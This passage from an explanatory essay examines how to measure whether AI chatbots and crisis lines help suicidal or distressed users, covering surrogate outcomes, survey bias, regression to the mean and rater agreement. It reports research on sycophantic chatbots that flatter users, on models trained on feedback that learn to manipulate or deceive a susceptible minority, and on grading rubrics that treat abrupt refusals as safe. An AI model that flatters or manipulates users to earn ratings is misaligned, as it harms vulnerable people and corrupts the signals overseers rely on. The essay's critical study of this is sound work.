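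The remaining assumption, comparability, requires people with the same background and short-term measures to have the same expected outcome in both datasets. A company might build its index from crisis-line callers because some researchers have tracked what happened to them later. But a caller who sounds calm has just confided in another person and may have agreed to a follow-up call, while a chatbot user who sounds equally calm may not have told anyone, so their expected outcomes may differ.

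Even an index built from a company's own users can go out of date when the chatbot changes. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without creating interest, so predictions based on the old relationship overestimate its sales. Similarly, if developers trained a chatbot to get users to say they felt better, those statements could lose their predictive value.

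Researchers cannot use the two datasets to check whether all these assumptions hold, because nobody in the experiment has a recorded outcome. Athey and colleagues could check theirs only because they had the Riverside outcomes and had set them aside. With six quarters of data, the surrogacy assumption passed the test but comparability failed. Employment in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than elsewhere among people with the same early records, although the final estimate was still close. When the researchers dropped the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points, so the early data alone could not establish whether the programme had helped.

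Small validation studies may not detect a bad proxy. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) tested a deliberately invalid one on data from a job-training experiment with 445 people. It used earnings in 1975, before the programme began, as a surrogate for earnings in 1978. Past earnings may help to predict future earnings, but the programme could not have changed them. When outcomes were available for 20% of participants, the surrogate index missed 92% of the programme's benefit. A diagnostic test for an invalid surrogate detected the problem in only 15% of random splits of the data, and in 37% when half the outcomes were available. Similarly, a user's history of suicide attempts could not show whether a chat helped, however well it predicted later attempts.

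Companies have more success with the method when they can observe the outcome and repeat the comparison many times. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) checked predictions against experiments at Netflix, where an A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of the service. The index and the two-month results agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant. However, about 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so an index that never found an effect would have agreed 79% of the time. Judged against the two-month results, decisions to launch a change based on the index had a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%. Those errors may be tolerable for a streaming service, which can measure its outcome two months later and reverse a bad decision. A company that never learns what happened to its distressed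 users could not calculate the error rates.

### Comparing effects across many trials

The Netflix exercise compared effects with effects. Medical researchers do something similar when they ask whether the trials in which a treatment improved the proxy most were also those in which it improved the outcome most. This is trial-level validation. For each trial i, they estimate the effect on the proxy, aᵢ, and the effect on the outcome, bᵢ, and fit a line:

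bᵢ = α + βaᵢ + eᵢ

Here α is the expected effect on the outcome when there is no effect on the proxy, β is how much the expected effect on the outcome changes with each unit of effect on the proxy, and eᵢ is the part of the effect on the outcome in trial i that the line does not explain. Each point on the graph is a whole trial. If the points lie close to the line, researchers can use the effect on the proxy in a new trial to predict the effect on the outcome, provided that the new intervention resembles the old ones. The proxy is a poor guide to that effect if the points are widely scattered, even if it predicts well which patients will do badly.

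*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a proxy can predict survival among patients even when treatments' effects on the proxy do not predict their effects on survival. One reason is that treatments can also affect survival without acting through the proxy. If a treatment's lethal side effects increase along with its benefit through the proxy, a larger improvement in the proxy may bring no gain in survival.

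In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), a caller's intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of later suicidality. This finding helps counsellors decide whom to worry about, but it doesn't show whether a style of call that reduces intent by the end also reduces suicidality weeks later. To find out, researchers would have to compare several styles of call and measure both effects for each.

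AI companies are well placed to do this for outcomes that are fairly common. If a company ran 50 experiments on its replies and questioned a random sample of users from each two weeks later, it could see whether the replies that raised helpfulness ratings most also reduced later distress most. For suicide, the method again runs into the problem of rare events. Researchers at Florida State University who reviewed randomised trials of many kinds of intervention said that nothing seemed to reduce suicide and self-injury by much more than 9%. By the sample-size formula, detecting a 9% reduction in a rare outcome takes roughly 1,850 events in the untreated group, compared with about 350 for a 20% reduction. Most trials have far fewer. If the true effects are all small and similar, and the estimates are noisy, a plot of effects on the proxy against effects on the outcome will show no clear trend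 even if the proxy is good.

### Whether suicidal ideation tracks attempts

Suicidal ideation is a natural proxy for suicide attempts. It is common, can change within weeks, and is a form of suffering worth reducing in itself. Treatments that reduce it also seem, on average, to reduce attempts.

*The Effect of Psychosocial Interventions on Suicidal Ideation and Self-Harm* covers the largest body of evidence here, 147 trials with 11,001 participants. Direct therapy, which targets suicidal thoughts or behaviour, reduced suicidal ideation by 0.39 standard deviations. Indirect therapy, which targets other problems such as depression, reduced it by 0.30. The published version, *Suicidal Ideation and Suicide Attempts After Direct or Indirect Psychotherapy* (2025), reports that the risk of a suicide attempt fell by 28% with direct therapy and 32% with indirect therapy.

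These averages are encouraging, but ideation and attempts could both fall on average even if the trials with the biggest drops in one were not those with the biggest drops in the other. Direct therapy had the larger estimated effect on ideation and the smaller one on attempts, although the estimates are too imprecise to draw much from this difference. *The effect of school‐based suicide prevention on suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, a meta-analysis of school programmes, reports that ideation was lower with the programme in 13 of 19 trials and attempts were lower in 9 of 12. These counts do not show whether ideation and attempts were lower in the same trials.

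Results by type of therapy are harder to interpret. In *Comparative Effectiveness of Individual, Group, Family and Combined Therapy Formats on Suicidality*, individual therapy reduced suicidal ideation by 0.33 standard deviations and attempts by 25%. Group therapy reduced ideation by 0.39 standard deviations, but attempts by only an estimated 8%. The researchers concluded that group therapy was not effective in reducing attempts. That conclusion is too strong, because the confidence interval ran from a 60% reduction to more than a doubling. Group therapy might improve the proxy, ideation, without reducing attempts, or there might have been too few attempts to tell.

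The clearest mismatch runs in the opposite direction. The Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program, the therapy in the ASSIP-OA protocol for older adults, is a brief treatment for people who have recently attempted suicide. In the original trial, *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide*, ideation declined over 24 months in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Yet the risk of another attempt was 83% lower in the therapy group (confidence interval 54% to 93%), according to the review *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations*. The trial was small, and an effect that large needs replication. The therapy may have helped people get through suicidal thoughts safely without making the thoughts less frequent or intense. Researchers who measured only ideation would probably have abandoned the therapy.

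## Asking the user at the end: satisfaction, helpfulness and mood

The quickest way to find out whether a conversation helped is to ask the user before they leave. Much of what researchers know about crisis chat services comes from end-of-chat surveys.

General-purpose chatbots usually put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. A thumbs-up shows that the user liked that message, but not whether they liked it for being kind, correct or funny. Crisis services more often ask about the whole conversation. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit whose volunteers answer people by text message, asks a yes-or-no question, "Did you find this conversation helpful?" It then asks whether texters now feel less, equally or more hopeful, depressed, overwhelmed and suicidal. To answer, texters have to remember how they felt at the start. Some services avoid this by asking for a distress score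 before and after the conversation.

A helpfulness rating measures what the user thought of the service. A distress score is closer to measuring an outcome, but it only covers how the user feels at the moment of answering.

### Who answers, and who has already left

*Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) analysed a year of Crisis Text Line surveys. Of 380,850 people who had texted on their own behalf, 85,877 (22.5%) answered the helpfulness question, and 86.5% of those said yes.

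Some of the people whose answers would matter most were never asked. Crisis Text Line does not send the survey when a counsellor has called the emergency services, so it misses people in the most immediate danger. The researchers also had no surveys from conversations of fewer than ten messages, which would include people who gave up early. A cut-off like this can exclude many people. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service* (Mazzer, 2025) kept only chats with at least ten messages from the person seeking help, which left 6,618 of 20,569 answered contacts.

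Of the 380,850 texters, 19.5% said they found the conversation helpful, 3% said they did not, and 77.5% did not answer the survey. The true share who found it helpful could be anywhere from 19.5% to 97%. Both extremes are implausible, but the true share could plausibly be far below the 86.5% found among respondents. For example, if 60% of all texters found the conversation helpful, and 32.5% of them answered the survey compared with 7.6% of the others, the survey would have produced the same response rate and the same 86.5%.

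Gould and colleagues checked for such a bias by giving more weight to respondents who resembled the people who had not answered, using 237 variables such as the time of day, the length of the conversation and the words in the messages. The weights barely changed the make-up of the sample, so the researchers left them out. This is mildly reassuring, but two people with similar transcripts can feel differently about the conversation, and the dissatisfied one may be less willing to fill in a form. The researchers acknowledged that unmeasured factors could still bias the results.

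Mazzer warns that people with better outcomes may be more likely to complete surveys. The bias could also run the other way, if angry users answer in order to complain and users who feel better leave without answering. One check is to ask the counsellors, who can give an opinion on every conversation. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, 82.6% of 259 suicidal users who answered a survey said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed. Counsellors thought the user felt better after 56% of 4,573 interventions. This gap is weak evidence of bias in the survey, because counsellors were unsure about another 34% of interventions, and their definite answers were favourable 85% of the time. The two groups of users also differed, so the comparison does not show the size or direction of the bias.

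Missing answers can also make the worse of two chatbots look better. In this invented example, a company randomly assigns 1,000 users to each version:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who stay and answer | 800 | 500 |
| Users who say it helped | 560 | 400 |
| Share of answers that are favourable | 70% | 80% |
| Favourable answers as a share of everyone who started | 56% | 40% |

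Version B gets the better rating because it drives away people who would have complained. Dividing by everyone who started removes that advantage, but it also counts every silent user as someone the chatbot did not help. Companies should report both figures.

### Helpful, but no less suicidal

Crisis Text Line's results are most informative when compared with those of Lifeline Crisis Chat, the online chat service of the American crisis line network. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline crisis chat interventions*, Gould, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) linked 13,130 of 39,911 pre-chat surveys, about a third, to a survey completed afterwards. Users were much less distressed at the end than at the beginning. Two-thirds of suicidal users said the chat had helped, and just under half said they were less suicidal.

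The Crisis Text Line researchers deliberately used similar questions, so the results are roughly comparable:

| | Lifeline Crisis Chat | Crisis Text Line |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal users in the sample | almost 84% | 23% |
| Found the conversation helpful | 66.8% | 86.5% |
| More hopeful | 31.5% | 37.8% |
| Less depressed | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Less overwhelmed | 37.5% | 39.5% |
| Less suicidal (suicidal users only) | 45% | 46.1% |

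Crisis Text Line leads the chat service by almost 20 percentage points on helpfulness, but by only one to six points on the questions about feelings. The researchers suggest that its better results may partly reflect its smaller share of suicidal users, who tend to give less favourable answers. That can't be the main reason for the gap in helpfulness, because nearly 90% of suicidal texters said the conversation had helped, compared with two-thirds of suicidal chat users. A funder who saw only the helpfulness ratings would think Crisis Text Line was far better, but would think the two services equally good after seeing only the answers about suicidal feelings.

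At least a fifth of suicidal chat users must have called the chat helpful without reporting that they were less suicidal. Someone can be grateful for company at three in the morning, or leave with a plan for getting through the night, and still have the same suicidal thoughts. Such help may still matter, since one brief therapy reduced suicide attempts without a clear effect on suicidal ideation.

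Almost a quarter of suicidal texters at Crisis Text Line left the question about suicidal feelings blank, and the "nearly half" figure (46.1%) counts them as if they had not improved. Among those who answered, about 60% felt less suicidal, 33% felt the same and 7% (1,010 people) felt more suicidal, though some of that 7% would have got worse anyway.

Texters who thought well of the counsellor rated the conversation much more highly. Among those who strongly agreed that the counsellor was genuinely concerned about them, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, compared with 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. The gap was smaller for hopefulness, with 62.0% of those who strongly agreed feeling more hopeful, compared with 8.9% of those who strongly disagreed. The researchers read this as support for training counsellors to build rapport, and they may be right. But texters answered all these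 questions on the same form within a few minutes, so a general good or bad feeling about the exchange could have influenced every answer.

The two measures can give opposite results, as they did for the youngest texters. Those aged 13 or younger had 47% higher odds of finding the conversation helpful than those aged 14 to 24, after adjustment for other differences. But among suicidal texters, the youngest group also had 56% higher odds of a worse answer on suicidal feelings. If Crisis Text Line had used helpfulness ratings to decide which age group needed better support, it would have overlooked these children.

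### Why distress falls without any help

Surveys before and after a conversation would have another problem even if everybody answered them. Distress that is unusually high when someone seeks help tends to fall whether or not the conversation helped (regression to the mean).

Suppose the average distress in a population is 4 out of 10, and the correlation between people's scores at two moments is 0.5. If scores are equally spread out at both moments and the relationship is linear, the expected second score is:

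E[X₂ | X₁ = x] = μ + ρ(x − μ)

Here x is the first score, μ is the population average and ρ is the correlation. For a person who first scores 8, the expected later score is 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 6, even without help. Someone who scores 8 is usually more distressed than average in general and is also feeling worse than is normal for them. The bad spell tends to ease while the general distress persists.

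Suppose people who arrive at 8 are expected to leave at 6 on average. If they leave at 5, a simple comparison of the two scores shows a three-point improvement, but two of those points were expected. If they leave at 7, they are a point worse off than expected.

The expected drop is smaller when the two scores are more closely correlated, and scores 20 minutes apart are probably more closely correlated than scores two weeks apart. With a correlation of 0.8, we would expect the person who arrived at 8 to leave at 7.2. But people may start a chat just as their distress peaks, which would make a quick fall more likely than at an arbitrary moment with the same score.

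*Immediate and Sustained Improvements in Mood and Stress Associated With Yuna* (McAlister, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI mental health coach that companies offer to their employees. Before each session, users had to rate their mood on a slider from "good" to "bad" and their stress on another from "low" to "high". They could rate both again afterwards. The app converted these ratings to scores from 0 to 1, with 1 the worst. Average scores for both mood and stress were 0.54 before sessions and 0.45 after them. The researchers estimated that mood improved by 0.55 standard deviations within a session and stress by 0.56.

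These would be substantial effects if Yuna had caused them, but the study had no control group, and regression to the mean could explain the whole average change under ordinary assumptions. If the users' usual mood score were 0.36 and the correlation between scores before and after a session were 0.5, people who arrived at 0.54 would leave at 0.45 on average. Nobody knows the users' usual score, because the app asked about mood only when they came for a session.

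Users who started out worst improved most. For every extra 0.10 on the starting score, the improvement was larger by about 0.05. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern if the correlation between starting and final scores were about 0.5, but so would a coach that helped the most distressed people most. McAlister and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out regression to the mean. They found similar results for first sessions and for people who used Yuna repeatedly, but both groups may have opened the app at a bad moment.

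Missing answers add to the uncertainty. Post-session ratings were missing for 75.3% of sessions, and the analysis of change covered 1,570 of 5,549 users. People who gave these ratings averaged 6.7 sessions, compared with 1.9 for those who did not. Users might also move the slider towards "good" because they could tell that the app was meant to make them feel better.

Among people who came back, mood at the start of a session improved by 0.0002 per session. At that rate, 100 sessions would improve it by 0.02, less than a quarter of the apparent gain from a single session. The gains may still have lasted, because people may wait until they feel bad before opening the app. But the result gives little support to the word "sustained" in the study's title, especially since the analysis excludes the 62% of users who had only one session.

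A control group accounts for regression to the mean because both groups regress. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* compared counsellors trained in motivational interviewing, a technique for drawing out a person's own reasons to change, with counsellors who worked as usual. Visitors improved on several measures, including suicidal ideation, with both kinds of counsellor, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. If they had studied only the trained counsellors, they could have credited the training with the improvement. The trial was not randomised and the training was short, so motivational interviewing might still work when counsellors learn it properly.

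An AI company could easily run such a comparison by randomly assigning some users to the chatbot and others to 20 minutes of a simple activity, such as writing in a diary. It could give both groups helpline details and collect the same scores from everyone. For users in crisis, it would be more ethical to compare two supportive versions of the chatbot.

### Evidence that ratings mean something

Ratings still have some value, because users know things about their own state that nobody else can observe, and feeling better is one purpose of a supportive conversation.

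The best support comes from Millstein's *Predictors of caller feedback evaluations following crisis and suicide hotline calls*, which studied 710 callers in crisis and 349 suicidal callers to American hotlines. In a telephone interview two weeks after the call, they answered 21 questions about their satisfaction. Their evaluations were significantly related to standardised measures of their psychological state during and after the call. Suicidal callers were more likely to say they had improved overall if their hopelessness had fallen more since the end of the call. Their answers were also related, less strongly, to how much their psychological pain had eased since the call began. Among callers in crisis, the closest link was with improvement in mood.

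Ratings given only out of politeness would not follow these measures. But the callers gave their ratings two weeks after the call, so the study is better evidence for asking people then than for asking at the end of a conversation. For suicidal callers, the ratings were most strongly linked to a change that happened after the call, which a new medicine or a reconciliation could have caused. People who feel better for any reason may rate the call more highly. Millstein concludes only that the ratings had some validity.

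Even so, a low rating is a good reason to examine a conversation. About 11,600 people told Crisis Text Line that the conversation had not helped, and a supervisor who read a sample of those conversations would probably learn something about what went wrong. A high rating is a much weaker reason to skip a review, because people can approve of a reply that makes their situation worse.

### Flattery gets better ratings

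Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user excessively. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which online commenters had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each person then read a randomly assigned AI reply that sided with either the narrator or the commenters, and answered as if they were the narrator. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a randomly assigned chatbot, either sycophantic or not.

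| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Reading a reply | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of response quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |

A developer choosing between the chatbots by their ratings would have picked the one that left people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Because the researchers assigned replies at random, regression to the mean and pre-existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain this result. An exploratory analysis found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may explain the effect.

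The participants were not in acute distress. The researchers chose conflicts with fairly low stakes, and they measured what participants intended to do, not whether anyone apologised. In the live chats, they also heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been right not to give way. The experiments therefore show that a higher rating can accompany a worse result on something else that matters, but not how often flattery harms a suicidal user. Sophie Rottenberg's mother was worried about one such result, isolation from other people.

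Chi, Ganesan and colleagues examined why people might miss the problem in *What Users Cannot See* (2026). They collected 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, answer each post with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored each reply on how far it soothed the writer, offered another way of looking at the situation ("reframing"), and endorsed the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame.

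Both the friend and the therapist soothed more than the default did. The friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Yet ordinary people recruited online rated the versions as similarly helpful and desirable. By majority vote, these raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that clinically trained raters had agreed on. They correctly recognised the absence of endorsement 86% of the time, so they weren't guessing. They may have missed endorsements because agreeing that someone has been wronged sounds much like sympathising with them.

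The raters were strangers reading about somebody else's trouble. The person who wrote the post might notice more, or might be even less inclined to object to a reply that took their side. Nobody measured what happened to the writers. Endorsement is also sometimes right, since a person whose partner is abusing them may need to hear that their account makes sense. The experiment shows only that two replies can differ in a way clinicians consider important and still get about the same helpfulness ratings.

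### When ratings become a training target

A misleading rating can do much more damage if a company uses it to train the model than if the company only reads it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual way to train on ratings, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare candidate replies and say which they prefer, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Raters who prefer flattery, even slightly, push the model towards it repeatedly over many comparisons.

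In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users. OpenAI later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had combined with other changes to weaken the main signal keeping flattery in check. Before the release, tests with a small number of users looked favourable, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Users' approval thus helped cause the problem and then failed to reveal it. Anderson and colleagues see the episode as a sign that sycophancy is a predictable result of optimising for short-term approval.

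*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, including users in therapy-like conversations. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with everyone else.

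The average rating would not reveal this. If 2% of users raised their rating from 4 to 5 out of 5 because a chatbot told them what they wanted to hear, and everyone else stayed at 4, the average would rise from 4.00 to 4.02. The models in that experiment were small by today's standards and the users were simulated, so it is weak evidence of how often current chatbots behave this way. The experiment is relevant here because people in crisis are also a small minority of a general chatbot's users.

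### Training on later answers

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. Developers would reward later results, such as less regret, clearer thinking and progress towards the user's own goals, rather than approval at the end of a turn. Users could choose whether the model carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The model would have to justify any pushback, and the user could overrule it.

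This would address the conflict that Cheng's team found, since someone who enjoyed being told they were right might regret it after two weeks of not speaking to their sister. But the proposal is meant for everyday guidance and general, non-clinical well-being, and it has not been shown to work for people in crisis.

The main technical obstacle is credit assignment, or working out which reply led to the outcome. A user might send 300 messages in a month, change jobs, start seeing a therapist and then answer one questionnaire. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, but a good questionnaire result could be due to any of the month's replies or to none of them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, and that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful.

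Comparing whole versions of a chatbot is more manageable. For an outcome measured as a score, each group needs about 2 × 7.85 / d² people, where d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, and 7.85 is the constant from the formula for rare events. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in distress after two weeks would take about 6,300 answers per version. If one user in five replied, the company would have to invite about 31,000 users of each version. A large company could do this easily, but the comparison would evaluate only the two versions, while training requires evaluations of thousands of individual replies.

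Later answers also have some of the problems of early ones. Users who have given up on the chatbot may not respond. If developers reward the chatbot for how much each user's distress falls, regression to the mean will make replies to the most distressed users look the most effective. Developers should therefore compare users who started at the same level of distress and received different replies by chance. A chatbot trained on follow-up questionnaires could also learn to make people report less regret, for example by persuading them that a bad decision was a good one. Developers would need to keep at least one measure of the outcome out of training to tell whether users were doing better or only reporting that they were.

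## Judging the transcript: de-escalation and safety ratings

Most people who text a crisis service never answer its survey, but all of them leave a transcript, which a rater can judge even if the user closed the app in anger. Some raters judge whether a reply was acceptable (a safety rating). Others rate de-escalation, often by comparing how the user wrote before and after the reply. For both, researchers write a rubric (a list of criteria), choose conversations, have clinicians or a language model score them, check how well the scorers agree, and report a rate.

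### Listening in on crisis lines

Crisis-line researchers were using this procedure long before chatbots became common. In silent monitoring, a researcher listens to a live call and fills in a checklist. *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers* (Mishara and Daigle, 1997) reports on 617 calls from suicidal people to two centres. Observers judged that suicidal urgency fell in 27% of the calls and depressed mood in 14%. In 68% of calls, the volunteer and the caller reached a "contract", a promise not to attempt suicide. According to follow-up data, callers kept just over 54% of these contracts, so an observer who counted every contract as a success would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

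*Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle, 2007) monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American centres. The quality of help varied greatly, and helpers did not assess suicide risk systematically. A companion paper compared what helpers did in 1,431 crisis calls with how callers had changed by the end. Callers tended to do better when helpers showed empathy and respect, took a supportive approach, made good contact and worked on the problem with the caller. Active listening, which includes reflecting back what the caller has said, had no significant link with how callers changed.

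This list may not work as a rubric for chatbots, because cooperative callers may make it easier for a helper to sound empathetic and may also be more likely to end the call calm. The observers also scored both the helper and the caller, so a good impression of one could have affected the score of the other. A randomised trial by Gould's team addresses the first problem. Callers whose counsellors had taken a course in suicide intervention showed larger reductions in suicidality and hopelessness than callers with untrained counsellors, according to *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*. The observers could still judge only what they heard before the caller hung up.

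*RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, contains the checklist that the research organisation RAND used in California. A monitor notes whether the counsellor asked about suicide, whether the caller was in imminent danger, and how well the counsellor connected with the caller. The monitor also rates the caller's distress from 0 to 3 at the start and end of the call. Monitors could contact a supervisor if a caller was still in imminent danger when the call ended, which someone reading an old transcript cannot usefully do.

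*Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) describes how RAND's monitors rated 241 calls to ten hotlines. National guidelines told counsellors to ask every caller about current and recent suicidal thoughts and about past attempts, unless the caller volunteered the information. Counsellors asked 69% about current thoughts, 25% about recent thoughts and 21% about past attempts. The monitors thought that distress fell in just under half of calls, and saw no change in most of the others.

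The counsellors knew that someone might be listening, so they may ask about suicide less often when no one is monitoring. The monitors also skipped callers under 18 and those too intoxicated to consent, some of whom may have been at high risk. Still, a monitor can hear whether a counsellor asked about suicide, and a supervisor who learns that only a fifth of callers were asked about past attempts knows what to teach. It is much harder to judge whether a caller's distress fell.

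### Writing the rubric

A narrow rubric can miss a lot about a chatbot's reply. OpenAI uses language models to grade replies on its standard safety tests, mainly by checking that they contain nothing its policies forbid. A reply that gave a helpline number and ended the conversation could pass.

Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, question whether such endings are harmless. In psychotherapy, ending treatment early often goes with worse outcomes, and on crisis lines an unplanned disconnection can interrupt de-escalation. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful. But a rubric that treats every refusal as safe can't detect whether a rule is causing harm.

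A rubric can also cover what a reply leaves out. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, had language models score simulated conversations against guidance from mental health professionals. Only 1.8% of sessions contained advice or behaviour classed as unproductive in the guidance. But when the simulated user had suicidal thoughts and never raised the crisis again, the assistant left out expected support in 59% of the scored sessions, most commonly following up or planning next steps. The assistant would therefore rate much worse if omissions were counted. Counting them requires a disputable judgement about what an assistant owes its user, since someone who has chosen not to revisit a crisis may not want a chatbot to bring it up.

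Ideally, researchers would have linked each criterion to later improvement. *What Makes Digital Support Effective?* (2023) examined online support chats and people's later symptom scores. Depression scores improved more when supporters reflected back what the person had said, while both depression and anxiety scores were worse when supporters gave information. A rubric that rewarded clear information might therefore reward the wrong thing, although supporters may also give more information to people who are already getting worse. The finding about reflecting is also hard to reconcile with the null result for active listening on crisis lines. Psychiatric News (2025) reported that callers who gave favourable ratings had less recurrence of suicidal thoughts, which gives some support for judging counsellors' behaviour.

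### Choosing the conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated graders found that 91% of its replies complied with the company's guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates did not represent those in ordinary use.

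Hard cases are useful because nearly every model would get a perfect score on easy ones, but the choice of cases can determine the result. In November 2025, OpenAI published scores for the same two versions on other test sets. The score rose from 0.858 to 0.943 on "self-harm/instructions" and was 0.893 for both versions on "self-harm/intent". OpenAI could truthfully have reported an improvement of 14 percentage points, 8.5 points or zero, depending on the test set.

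The length of the test conversation also matters. Morrin and colleagues point out that many tests use a single message or about five exchanges, whereas harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gives no starting rate. If the 50% is a relative improvement, the rate could have risen from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

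Researchers also have to decide which version of the chatbot to test. Anthropic has run its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a chat, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. In June 2026, it reported that its new models' replies on these topics had become worse in some respects, and that changes to the system prompt on its own chat site had largely fixed the problem. Testing without the system prompt revealed a real weakness, but did not show what visitors to that site would see. The results may have been closer to what people see in other companies' products, which use their own instructions.

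A test set also becomes less informative if developers train a model on it, because the model may learn those cases without improving on others.

### Scoring the replies and checking agreement

OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review replies. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o (n = 630). The automated evaluation compared the new GPT-5 with an earlier GPT-5, so the clinicians' result does not directly confirm it. Across suicide, other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

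Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater approved their usual share of replies at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

At 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa depends on how often the clinicians approve replies. If two clinicians each approve half the replies, they will both approve 25% and both reject 25% by chance, so pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If each approves 80%, pₑ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa is only 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19.

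| Observed agreement | Kappa if each approves 50% | Kappa if each approves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

OpenAI's announcement gave neither kappa nor the share of replies that clinicians approved, so readers can't tell which column applies. The difference matters most for the bad replies. If two clinicians agree on 74% of replies and each approves half, a reply that one rejects has a 74% chance of being rejected by the other. If each approves 80% and agreement stays the same, that chance falls to 35%.

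Kappa can also make raters look worse than they are. When Min and colleagues had two people check facts that a model had extracted from users' chats, kappa was only 0.30, largely because most of the facts were correct, which made chance agreement high. Kappa adjusted for this imbalance (2pₒ − 1) was 0.60, which corresponds to 80% raw agreement (pₒ). The adjusted figure is fair to the raters, but a low ordinary kappa is still a concern for a company looking for rare dangerous replies, because its raters may agree on little except the easy cases.

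RAND found that agreement depended heavily on the question. Two monitors who scored the same 18 calls agreed 80% of the time about current suicidal ideation. For scaled ratings, RAND used intraclass correlations, which are close to 1 when raters give similar scores and the calls differ clearly from one another. The correlation was 0.92 for distress at the start of the call and 0.79 for distress at the end, but only 0.56 for empathy, 0.37 for respect and 0.00 for discussing feelings. The last correlation may be zero only because callers discussed their feelings in nearly every call, so the scores would have varied little. All these figures are rough because they come from 18 calls, and RAND revised its instructions afterwards. Still, empathy and respect were among the qualities that Mishara's team had linked to better results.

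Random rating mistakes tend to make improvements look smaller. Suppose raters reject 80% of bad replies and 10% of good ones. If a new model halves the true share of bad replies from 20% to 10%, the share that raters reject will fall from 24% to 17%, a reduction of only 29%.

Mistakes that all raters share are more serious because they don't lower agreement. A language model can score thousands of conversations consistently, but if its developer wrote the same preferences into the grader and the chatbot, high scores may show only that the two match. Clinicians who help write a company's ideal replies may likewise favour similar ones when they rate conversations.

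Even accurate scores may be weak evidence of the outcome. In the study where training crisis-chat counsellors in motivational interviewing brought visitors no clear extra benefit, coders agreed closely on which techniques the counsellors used, and most of those techniques were consistent with the training. Counting them would have given too favourable a picture. The researchers noticed that counsellors had not got visitors to talk enough about change, which may explain the lack of clear benefit.

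### Reporting a rate, and comparing it with last year's

In August 2026, OpenAI published scores for several models on its standard self-harm test, where higher is better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.934 |

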